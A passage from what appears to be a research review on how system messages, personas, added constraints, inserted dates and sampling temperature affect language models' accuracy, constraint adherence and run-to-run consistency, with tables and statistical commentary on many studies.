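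Varshney and Yadav also fine-tuned the model to write the list and answer from it. On the kinds of constraint used in training, the fine-tuned model's lists were exactly right on 92% of turns. The instruction to write the list then raised persistence from 85.5% to 93.7%, though it also raised relapse from 20.3% to 25.8%. The same instruction had badly hurt adherence to active rules before the model was trained to carry it out.

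These results come from a small model released in 2024, and a much stronger one might keep an accurate list without special training. The experiment also doesn't show whether the untrained model would have done better with the same request in the user message. Writing the list is an extra task, which could have interfered with the answer wherever the request appeared.

### The cost in accuracy

The experiments so far measure whether models follow instructions, but a system message that imposes new constraints may also make a model worse at the underlying task. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* tests this with VSysBench, which takes questions about images from an existing benchmark and adds a constraint in the system message, such as tagging each object with its location or answering in JSON. The set has 2,258 combinations of question and constraint from 514 images. GPT-5 Mini judges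 separately whether each response follows the constraint and whether it answers the question correctly.

Accuracy fell for all 16 models. The table gives results for six of them on user requests that were compatible with the system message.

| Model | Accuracy with default prompt (%) | Accuracy with constraint (%) | Drop in points | Constraint followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 30.7 | 79.4 |
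| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 50.8 | 28.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 27.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 41.9 | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.1 | 46.2 | 31.9 | 60.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.6 | 10.6 | 26.0 | 19.1 |

The researchers call this loss a "constraint tax" and put it at 30% to 70% of the original accuracy. Because the figure is relative, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a larger loss (71%) than Claude Opus 4.7 (37%), even though LLaVA lost fewer percentage points.

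The measured loss in accuracy depends heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7's constrained answers scored 70.8% when GPT-4o rescored them and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Compared with the original 83.1% under the default prompt, this reduces the loss from 30.7 points to 12.3 or 7.2. GPT-5.4's loss falls from 27.3 points to 7.7 or 3.6. These smaller figures are rough because the two judges didn't rescore the answers given under the default prompt, which a more lenient judge might also have scored higher.

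One of the benchmark's examples shows how a strict judge could overstate the loss. The question is whether an aeroplane is taking off or landing, and the reference answer is "taking off". The system message requires the technical language of pilots, with explanations in brackets. The ideal answer written for the benchmark describes the plane as just past rotation and entering its initial climb-out. That answer is correct and obeys the system message, but it never uses the words "taking off".

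If obedience simply traded off against accuracy, responses that follow the constraint would also be less accurate than those that ignore it. The published results include overall accuracy and a joint score, which counts accuracy only when the response follows the constraint and gives zero otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7's joint score was 42.9%, and 79.4% of its responses followed the constraint, so accuracy among those responses was 42.9 / 0.794, or about 54%. The other 20.6% of responses contributed the remaining 9.5 points of overall accuracy, so their accuracy was about 46%.

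The same calculation gives 49% and 45% for GPT-5.4, and obedient responses do better for every model tested. Easier questions may lead to both better answers and better compliance, so compliance itself could still make answers worse. But the results suggest that much of the loss comes from something that affects all the responses, such as the added complexity of the prompt or the way the judge evaluates unusual answers.

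Fourteen of the 16 models scored lowest on constraints about how to handle the image, which required them to number objects individually, cite visual evidence or give locations. Claude Opus 4.7's joint score, for example, was 37.8% on these and 47.3% on format constraints. The other two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did slightly worse on constraints about background knowledge, which include bans on identifying a subject by name.

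Extra reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. The researchers tested four proprietary models with thinking mode on and off. Turning on thinking mode raised the joint score for the GPT-5.4 models in nearly every category but often lowered it for the Claude models, especially when the user contradicted the system message. The researchers suspect that the models responded differently because of differences in training.

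VSysBench's baseline was the default system prompt, and no condition put the constraint in the user message. The drop in accuracy therefore came from adding these constraints, and the system role may have had little to do with it. A developer who needs JSON output or location tags might see a similar drop wherever the instruction goes.

### Mixed reports of better performance

The papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed in *Prompt Governance?* disagree about whether system-level instructions improve accuracy, and about other questions of prompting. Several find that longer or more specific prompts work better. Others report that fine-tuning works better than prompting, that long prompts add delay and expense, or that assigning a persona lowers performance. Neumann and colleagues describe the gains as uneven and dependent on context. Two papers they cite on opposite sides show why such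 findings need not conflict.

They cite Liang, Talebi Kalaleh and Mei (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis*, for gains from field-specific instructions. Liang and colleagues had models read descriptions of building frames and write Python code to calculate the forces in them. The prompt already included a worked example with its code, and Liang and colleagues added rules for things the models had got wrong, such as how to identify the left side of a frame from its coordinates and how to check that the number of columns matches the description.

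On a frame with two storeys on one side and one on the other, GPT-4o succeeded in five of ten runs without the added rules and eight of ten with them. On another frame, with beams overhanging both sides, it applied the loads correctly in seven of ten runs without a rule about their direction and in all ten with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed that task without the rule and improved with it.

These gains are plausible but uncertain. If the rules had no effect, a difference at least as large as GPT-4o's would still occur about 35% of the time on the first frame and 21% on the other, by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Comparing results within each frame and then combining the comparisons lowers the probability to about 6%. Liang and colleagues also chose problems on which they had already seen the model make the relevant mistakes, so the average gain across all 20 of their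 problems could be smaller. They call for larger tests and caution that ambiguous instructions may do worse than none, though they did not measure this.

It isn't clear whether the system role was used. The "system instructions" are part of a template that also holds the worked example and the question, so the term may just mean standing guidance. Either way, the rules gave the model specific engineering knowledge about problems it was getting wrong. The effect came from the content of the rules, which might have worked equally well in the user message.

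The review cites a null result from Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Different Prompts on the Quality of GPT-4 Responses*. They gave GPT-4 three Reddit posts in which people caring for relatives with dementia asked for advice. They paired each post with every combination of four system messages and three versions of the task instruction, producing 36 responses. One system message was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", and the others described an experienced dementia clinician, a neuropsychologist and a social worker. Two clinicians rated each response from 0 to 5.

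The choice of system message had no significant effect on quality or length. This is weak evidence that system messages in general make no difference, because every condition had one and the four differed mainly in persona. A separate opening prompt, the same in all conditions, already asked for safe, helpful and evidence-based advice. The ratings also left little room for improvement, since 16 of the 36 responses scored 5, 16 scored 4 and four scored 3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may have hidden subtle differences. The review also cites their study as evidence that instructions become unstable over several turns, but their experiment did not test this.

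The task instructions did affect the responses in the same experiment. Average length ranged only from 386 to 424 words across the four system messages, but it was 309 words with the basic task instruction, 340 with a specified structure added, and 546 with both the structure and a request for as much detail as possible. Specifying a structure made the layout more consistent, although all the responses already covered the three requested topics without it. Clinicians rated the longest responses no higher, and some of these included unnecessary advice, such as a full cognitive assessment for a patient who already had a diagnosis. GPT-4 clearly responded to the added instructions, but they were specific requests in the user's part of the prompt.

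## Roles and personas in the system message

A persona line such as "You are a cardiologist" changes how a model writes, but it usually makes little difference to accuracy on questions with known answers. Experiments have found that models follow explicit constraints less well with a persona than without one.

### What changes in the writing

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The system message was neutral, named a generic expert in the field, or gave a fuller description of a specialist chosen to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without information about which system message had produced them.

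| System message | Expert depth | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 |
| Generic expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 |
| Matched specialist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 |

The specialist's answers seemed more expert but were harder to read, and accuracy hardly changed. The gain in apparent expertise and the loss in readability nearly cancelled out, so the overall averages for the three prompts were within 0.02 of each other. Answers also got longer, with more caveats and technical terms, which a judging model may partly misclassify as depth.

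The value of the trade depended on the type of question. The matched specialist scored slightly higher than the neutral prompt on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates reduces inflation (4.32 against 4.44). A developer who wants a cautious professional tone may find a persona useful even if it doesn't change the facts in the answer.

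### The early case for role-play

The belief that personas also improve reasoning comes largely from Kong, Zhao and colleagues' *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023). They opened each conversation with a user message that gave GPT-3.5 a role suited to the task, such as an excellent maths teacher with the user as a student. They sampled several replies to this message, chose the one that best captured the role, and put the same opening exchange before every question. The persona was therefore in the user message and the chosen reply, not in the system message.

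The table gives percent accuracy on seven of the 12 benchmarks. It includes a competing method that adds "Let's think step by step" to the question.

| Task | Question alone | Step by step | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Everyday reasoning (StrategyQA) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
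| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Tracking coin flips | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

Role-play scored higher than the question alone on ten of the twelve benchmarks. On the other two, where GPT-3.5 already scored above 97%, role-play scored at most 0.3 points lower. The three largest gains came on the last three tasks in the table, for which the model did not normally write out its reasoning. Role-play prompted it to do so, but so did the step-by-step instruction, which scored higher on two of the three. The role prompts also explained the task. The prompt for the letter puzzle, for example, described a teacher who was already teaching students to join last letters into a new word.

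Kong and colleagues also tested increasingly detailed versions of the maths teacher prompt on AQuA. Simply telling the model to be a maths teacher raised accuracy from 53.5% to 57.1%. Describing the teacher as excellent and the user as a student raised it to 60.2%, and using the full opening exchange raised it to 63.8%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 254 questions, so the simplest prompt gained only nine correct answers. That is a gain of 3.6 points, with a margin of error of roughly ±9 points.

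Expertise doesn't explain the whole gain either. With the full exchange, the model scored 59.8% on AQuA both as a police officer and as a farmer, almost as much as it did as a mathematician (60.2%). On SVAMP, it scored 82.3% both as a police officer and as a mathematician. Roles that implied poor work lowered accuracy, and the model scored 45.3% on AQuA as a beginner at maths.

### Later models

These gains hold only partly for newer models. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. They told each model that it was an expert in some role and should use that expertise to think step by step. They placed this text before the question, after it or on both sides. Their table compares the best role and placement with two baselines, the question alone and the ordinary step-by-step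 instruction. The figures below are for OpenAI's models and use the stronger baseline.

| Model | AQuA, baseline (%) | AQuA, best role (%) | GSM8K, baseline (%) | GSM8K, best role (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69.29 | 78.74 | 88.48 | 88.78 |
| GPT-4o | 72.44 | 80.31 | 89.08 | 88.48 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.98 | 77.95 | 87.87 | 86.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.04 | 86.22 | 89.16 | 87.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.31 | 82.68 | 86.96 | 85.75 |

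The two GPT-4o models gained about eight or nine points on AQuA, close to what Kong and colleagues found. The GPT-4.1 models gained one to two and a half points there, and four of the five models did slightly worse on GSM8K. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-4.1 rose from 87.2% to 94.4%, while GPT-4o mini fell from 92.6% to 84.8%.

Reporting the best combination also overstates the method's benefit. Khan and colleagues tested 24 combinations of role and placement on GPT-4o mini and on each of the two smaller GPT-4.1 models. If the true effect were zero but scores varied for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 24 would come out about three points ahead on average. That could explain the smaller gains on AQuA, but probably not GPT-4o's, because they tested only one role on that model, in three placements.

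The largest gain in the study, 44 points for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, also looks suspicious, because the role may mainly have led the model to write its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Khan and colleagues used a program to extract the chosen letter from each response. The model's baseline of 23.2% is close to guessing among five options, yet it scored 85% on GSM8K with the same step-by-step instruction.

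The role again mattered less than expected. GPT-4o mini scored 79.5% on AQuA when told to be a politician, slightly more than with its best expert role, but 20.1% when told to be a poet. Khan and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems before they answer. A persona that helps mainly by prompting a model to write out its steps would help these models less.

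### 162 roles and no persona

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested personas much more broadly. They used 162 roles, including 112 occupations, and most of the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Some prompts assigned the role to the model and others to the person it was addressing. The control was the question with no role.

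None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy across the models. Most made no significant difference, and some made answers worse. More roles harmed Llama 3 70B than the smaller Llama model, while none significantly affected the 7B or 72B version of Qwen2.5. Accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher when the role matched the subject than when it was unrelated.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton Generative AI Labs, similarly found no consistent benefit from expert personas, according to the summary by Kassis (2026) in *Scientific Agents*. The report tested six models on difficult science questions and part of a harder version of MMLU.

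### Choosing a persona in hindsight

When Zheng and colleagues took the best of the 162 personas for each question, accuracy rose substantially, but choosing the best persona required the answer key. Choosing this way raises the score even if no persona contributes any expertise. If a model guesses at random among four options, and guesses again with each persona, any one persona gives the right answer 25% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Real answers vary much less between personas, so the actual gain is smaller.

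A useful method has to choose a role before the answer is known. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods, including using the role that did best on separate training questions, using the role whose wording was most similar to the question, and training classifiers to predict the best role. One classifier identified the question's subject with 78% accuracy, then used the best role for that subject. All the methods did far worse than choosing the role in hindsight. Most were only slightly better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen they were worse. Knowing the subject was evidently not enough to predict which persona would produce the right answer.

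### Relevant and irrelevant details

In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues devised three tests based on what a persona ought to do. They ran the tests on nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

Expertise advantage is accuracy with a relevant expert persona minus accuracy with none, and should be zero or higher. Robustness concerns details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour. It is the same difference in accuracy for the worst persona in the group, and should be zero. Fidelity measures whether accuracy follows relevant attributes in the expected order, so that a graduate beats someone with a primary school education. Its score is Kendall's *τ*:

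*τ* = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs.

With three levels of expertise there are three pairs. If one is the wrong way round, *τ* is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Expert personas made performance significantly worse on 0% to 22% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. On many of the other tasks, they made no significant difference. Llama 3.1 70B had the best results. It never did significantly worse with an expert tailored to the question, and it improved on 37% of tasks when the expert had a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. With very narrow experts, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

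The tailored experts produced a significant average gain, unlike Zheng and colleagues' fixed list of roles. But another model had read each question and written a suitable field of expertise, so the persona also contained a hint about the question's topic, which may explain some of the gain.

Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or colour, hurt performance more than they should have. The worst name or colour made a significant difference on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Using the worst persona exaggerates the typical harm, just as choosing the best one exaggerates the benefit. If names had no effect on average but scores varied with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of 12 names would still score about 1.6 points below average. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by also estimating average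 effects with a regression, and found that names and colours still significantly lowered accuracy.

Fidelity was weaker. In the regressions, each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, each step in specialization by 0.8, and each step towards the right field by 0.2. On most individual tasks, experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated one performed about equally well.

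Larger models made better use of expert personas matched to the question and distinguished more clearly between relevant and irrelevant fields, but they were no more robust to irrelevant attributes such as names and colours. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore such attributes. They also had the models answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. These methods made models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust but made smaller models worse. With a small model, leaving out a decorative name is probably safer than telling the model to ignore it.

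### Full professional profiles

A one-line role might be too short to convey expertise. Kassis tested this with a public collection of 503 system prompts for scientists and engineers. The prompts have a median length of 2,549 words, and each describes a profession's methods, tools, common mistakes and reporting standards. Kassis works for K-Dense, which created the collection.

Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 questions from nine science benchmarks under five system messages: "You are a helpful assistant", a full profile from the matching field, only the opening role sentence of that profile, a full profile from an unrelated field, and a general guide to scientific rigour. The user message stayed the same across all five, and a program scored the answers.

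Accuracy with the matching profile was 0.6 points lower than with the helpful assistant line (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). It was 0.5 points lower than with the role sentence alone, so the role sentence and the helpful assistant line differed by only about 0.1 points. Accuracy was also 0.3 points lower with the matching profile than with the unrelated one, so there was no sign that the matching profile's professional knowledge helped.

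To check how much the result varied by chance, Kassis repeated the experiment three times with 280 questions from one benchmark. The profile changed the score by +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points relative to the baseline. A developer who ran only the first repetition might have reported a small improvement. The profiles also made each successful answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive, partly because the model wrote more.

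Agents did worse with the profiles on BioMysteryBench, which has them analyse biological data files with software tools. Over three runs of 60 problems, they solved 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile and 56.7% with the baseline, a difference of −10.0 points (interval −16.7 to −3.3). The difference varied widely between runs, at −11.7, −18.3 and 0.0 points.

Much of this gap came from limits on tokens and time. Each turn resent the long profile, which used up more of the token allowance. Agents with the profile hit a limit in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 for the baseline. They solved about 18 fewer problems in total, so the 27 additional stops could account for the entire loss. In the first run, both groups solved about 88% of the problems they finished within the limits, though the prompt may have affected which problems those were. With a larger budget, an agent might solve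 as many problems with the profile as without it, but it would still use more tokens.

### The cost in constraint adherence

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, provide the most direct comparison of constraint adherence with and without a persona. They took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role, and made two versions of each that differed only in whether the role was present. Both versions had the same added constraints, such as a word count, a required keyword or a fixed closing phrase, which a program checked strictly. A language model scored the responses' depth of expertise from 1 to 5. The table shows six of the eight models.

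| Model | Perfect responses, no persona (%) | Perfect responses, persona (%) | Change in points | Expert depth, no persona | Expert depth, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | −20.1 | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −17.0 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | −29.3 | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | −30.1 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | −28.9 | 3.24 | 4.20 |
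| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | −24.5 | 2.56 | 3.55 |

All eight models followed the constraints less often with a persona, with drops of 17 to 30 points. These drops are several times the average drop that Mu and colleagues measured when they moved constraints into the system message. Most models gave deeper answers with the persona, but answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B were barely deeper.

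One request asked for an approach to detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, in exactly eight sentences with a set closing phrase. When "as a data scientist" was added, the answer used more suitable statistical methods and gave separate treatment advice for the two injuries, and its depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. A model writing like a specialist has more to fit into the same eight sentences. However, adjusting for length barely changed the general decline in constraint following, so longer answers don't explain it. The decline was greatest for constraints on content and smaller for those on the outer structure of the response.

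The drop is surprisingly large for such a small change in wording. After the first turn, a simulated user wrote follow-up questions based on the model's earlier answers, so the two conversations could diverge. If the constraint scores include later turns, some of the drop may come from that divergence. In the sepsis example, the role was also part of the user's request, so these figures are evidence about the persona text and may not fully apply to a persona in the system message.

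Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) did put the persona in the system message. In *Persistent Personas?*, they gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, and compared them with the same models without a persona. The constraints came from IFBench, a test similar to IFEval, with requirements such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Models with a persona met fewer constraints at most points in the conversation, even though the personas faded as it went on.

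The gap was smaller for larger models but remained significant even for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These characters have strong voices, which may interfere with precise wording more than a plain job title would. A developer who wants only a formal tone or technical vocabulary could ask for that directly and test whether the persona adds anything.

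## Consistency across repeated runs and small prompt changes

A system message that prescribes a strict format seems to make the length of a model's outputs more consistent across runs, but the evidence that it makes their content more consistent is much weaker. Editing the system message also adds variation, and changing only a date in it can alter a model's benchmark score.

### Variation within and between system messages

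A model's outputs can differ because the model samples tokens at random or because someone has changed the prompt. Let *Y* be a score for one output, such as its length, or 1 if it meets a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Let *S* be the system message, drawn at random from a set of alternatives. The law of total variance then gives

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

Var(*Y* | *S*) is the variance of the score across repeated runs with one system message. Its average over all the messages, E[Var(*Y* | *S*)], is the within-message variance. E[*Y* | *S*] is the average score under one message, and its variance across messages, Var(E[*Y* | *S*]), is the between-message variance.

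*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two models that judge whether answer A or answer B is better. Both choose A half the time overall. The first chooses at random under every prompt, while the second always chooses A under half of the prompts and always chooses B under the rest. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, both judges have a total variance of 0.25. For the first judge, all of that variance is within prompts, and for the second, all of it is between prompts. The second judge would therefore look perfectly consistent in a test that only repeated a single prompt.

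A developer who has settled on one system message faces only the variation in outputs under that message. So Mahmoudi and colleagues' claim that omitting the system message reduces consistency means that outputs vary more without a system message than with a clear one. Testing this requires comparing the spread of outputs in the two conditions, not just their averages.

Many experiments on prompts take only one output per prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that this mixes the prompt's effect with chance and can exaggerate the prompt's importance. Chance can shift the result even with hundreds of questions, as Kassis found by repeating the test of professional profiles. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in correctness among question difficulty, sensitivity to prompt changes, and variation between runs.

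### Meeting a constraint on every run

Small gains in adherence matter more when a model has to succeed every time. If each run independently meets a constraint with probability *p*, five runs all meet it with probability *p*⁵. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the chance that all five succeed from about 59% to 77%.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. If a model instead always meets the constraint on 90% of requests and never does on the other 10%, average adherence is still 90%, but all five runs succeed on 90% of requests too. With average adherence of 90%, the five-run rate can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, depending on how much the requests differ, so a tester has to repeat each request to measure it.

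A model can also be consistently wrong. If it meets a pass-or-fail constraint with probability *p*, the variance under one message is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 whether *p* is 0.95 or 0.05. Improving adherence from 10% to 50% would make the model less consistent, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.25.

### Output length with and without a system prompt

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, directly tested repeated outputs with and without a system prompt. They wanted to predict the length of a model's answers, which helps a company schedule requests on its hardware. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 500 beginner-level Python problems from the MBPP benchmark 16 times each, eight times with a system prompt and eight without, and kept the other settings the same.

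The system prompt typically made answers shorter and often reduced the variance of their length. The average distance of an answer's length from the mean or median for its problem also tended to fall. Wang and colleagues report these reductions for a large fraction of the problems but do not state an average effect.

The system prompt came from *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different one for most of its datasets. The MBPP version, presumably the one used in this test, tells the model that it is a helpful coding assistant. It requires step-by-step reasoning inside one pair of tags and Python code inside another, and bans markdown code blocks and any text outside the tags. Without these rules, a model may add an introduction on one run and usage examples on the next. Banning optional material is an obvious way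 to make length more predictable, and the ban might work just as well in the user message.

Shorter answers also vary less in absolute terms. If a system prompt halved the length of every answer, the average deviation would halve and the variance would fall to a quarter, even though the lengths still varied by the same percentage. This test uses only absolute measures, so some of the improvement may come from the shorter answers.

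Wang and colleagues measured only length in this comparison, so the steadier length doesn't show whether the system prompt made the code more similar or more often correct. Two functions of 60 tokens can use different algorithms, and one may pass its tests while the other fails.

Answers to the same request still varied considerably in length with a system prompt. Wang and colleagues used one throughout their main experiments, sampling each request 16 times at a temperature of 0.8. For the median coding request, the Qwen model's answers differed from their median length by an average of about 22 tokens. Across two models and four kinds of task, the typical deviation was between 11.5% and 18.2% of the median length. In 100 further runs of one coding request, the longest answer was 2.4 times the median length.

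### Instructions to be consistent

A developer can ask for consistency directly in the system prompt. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read 1,000 customer-support records and answer three questions, such as what the top three customer pain points were. They tried three system prompts, with ten runs per question. The first gave only the task and the output format. The second also told the model to work from individual records upwards. The third was written for consistency and required standard labels, stable boundaries between categories, no overlap and fixed rules for breaking ties.

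Bagal and colleagues measured how much the list of themes changed between two runs. If the lists have *K*₁ and *K*₂ themes and *M* of them match, then

theme churn = 1 − 2*M* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂).

Churn is 0 when all the themes match and 1 when none do. Two lists of five themes with one in common have a churn of 0.8.

The consistency prompt had the lowest average churn of the three, but this was still 0.803. That is the average of 0.765 for a single call to the model and 0.841 for a workflow that split the records into ten batches and merged the results. An agent that looked up categories already assigned to each record had a churn of 0.104. Storing the categories outside the model improved consistency far more than instructing the model to choose them consistently.

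Measured churn depends on when two differently worded themes count as the same. In a related test with Claude Fable 5 and the same number of records, churn ranged from 0.44 with lenient matching to 0.81 with strict matching, so some of the instability is in the labels rather than the underlying findings. Every condition included a system prompt, so the experiment compares wordings and does not measure the effect of leaving it out. Bagal and colleagues stress that they measured stability, not correctness.

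Models can be very consistent without special instructions when the task offers few possible answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs of one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.2, in which models predicted how particular people would answer two survey questions. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other, so consistency depended heavily on the model.

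### Changing only the date

Part of a system message may change without the developer's knowledge. The chat templates of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models insert the current date above the developer's text, and some API providers add it on their own servers. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, measured the effect of the date by running nine models with every date in 2024 and the rest of the prompt fixed. A language model checked the questions and found none whose answer depended on the date.

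The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores on its best and worst dates. GPQA, like MMLU, is a multiple-choice test, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.11 | 4.53 | 9.85 | 7.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.38 | 4.04 | 3.03 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 2.11 | 2.43 | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.40 | 3.51 | 3.03 | 1.83 |
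| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.51 | 6.06 | 14.42 | 6.71 |
| Average of all nine models | 2.30 | 3.80 | 7.75 | 4.81 |

Changing the date in the prompt shifted accuracy by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on GSM8K maths problems. No date reliably raised or lowered accuracy. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two models on the same test, a given date moved both models' accuracy in the same direction from their yearly averages only 51% of the time. On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy without a date fell within the range for dated prompts, so the date added noise without generally helping or hurting. The accuracy of GPT-5.1, whose provider inserts the date, varied by up to 4 points over one week.

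The typical effect of a date is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst of 366 dates. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures this typical effect better and puts sources of variation on a common scale. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, changing the date produced a coefficient of 0.78%. Average accuracy was about 67%, so the standard deviation was roughly 0.5 points, a quarter of the 2.11-point gap between the best and worst dates.

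Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same model and test to compare the date with other influences. Changing the order of the answer options gave a coefficient of 0.75%, and changing how many questions the computer processed at once gave 0.61%. Changing the wording of the system prompt gave 0.78%, the same as changing the date. The six wordings included "You are a helpful assistant.", a description of an expert in multiple-choice questions, and an empty prompt.

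One of the six system prompts was empty, so this result also gives some evidence about leaving the system prompt out. If doing so had sharply lowered accuracy, the coefficient would have been larger. But the test covered one small model on one benchmark, and six wordings give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the coefficient is about 0.5% to 1.9%.

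The model was unsure of most of the answers that changed. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen option an average probability of 84% on questions where its answer was the same for every date, and 42% where it changed. When the top options have similar probabilities, a small edit to the system message can change which one the model picks. Longer answers involve more of these close choices, and one different word early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

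The multiple-choice results isolate the between-message variance because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read each answer directly from the model's token probabilities. Without sampling, the within-message variance was zero. For maths and code, they used each model's default temperature with a fixed random seed, which made repeated runs with the same date identical. But a new date slightly shifts the token probabilities, so the same seed may produce a different sample. Some of the 14-point gap on GSM8K may therefore be run-to-run variation. Testing several seeds per date would have revealed this.

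The maths test also seems to have been small. Eight of the nine published gaps on GSM8K are multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the models answered about 132 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions. If so, the largest gap is about 19 questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, or fixing it and reporting it with the results.

### Lower temperature and sensitivity to wording

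Developers often lower the temperature to make outputs more repeatable. This reduces the variance across runs with the same system message but can increase the variance between system messages. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time with one system message and 40% of the time with another. The within-message variance is 0.24 and the between-message variance is 0.01. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the more likely option, which is A with the first message and B with the second. The within-message variance falls to zero and the between-message variance rises to 0.25.

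Feng and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B judge pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but raised the researchers' measure of dependence on wording from 0.011 to 0.054. An estimate that didn't correct for having only four calls per condition did not show this increase, because random disagreement had inflated the estimate at temperature 1.

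These instructions were for a judging task, and Feng and colleagues did not test the system role separately. But a developer who gets identical outputs at temperature zero should still check whether a small edit to the system message changes them.

### How much the choice of system message matters

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, estimated how much of the variation in outputs comes from the choice of system prompt, because they wanted a way to detect stolen prompts. For each benchmark, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated prompt that set a different task in the same field, such as checking drug interactions instead of making a diagnosis. Four models answered 250 questions per benchmark, three times with each prompt. Chen and colleagues then compared the outputs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers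 that represent the meaning of a text.

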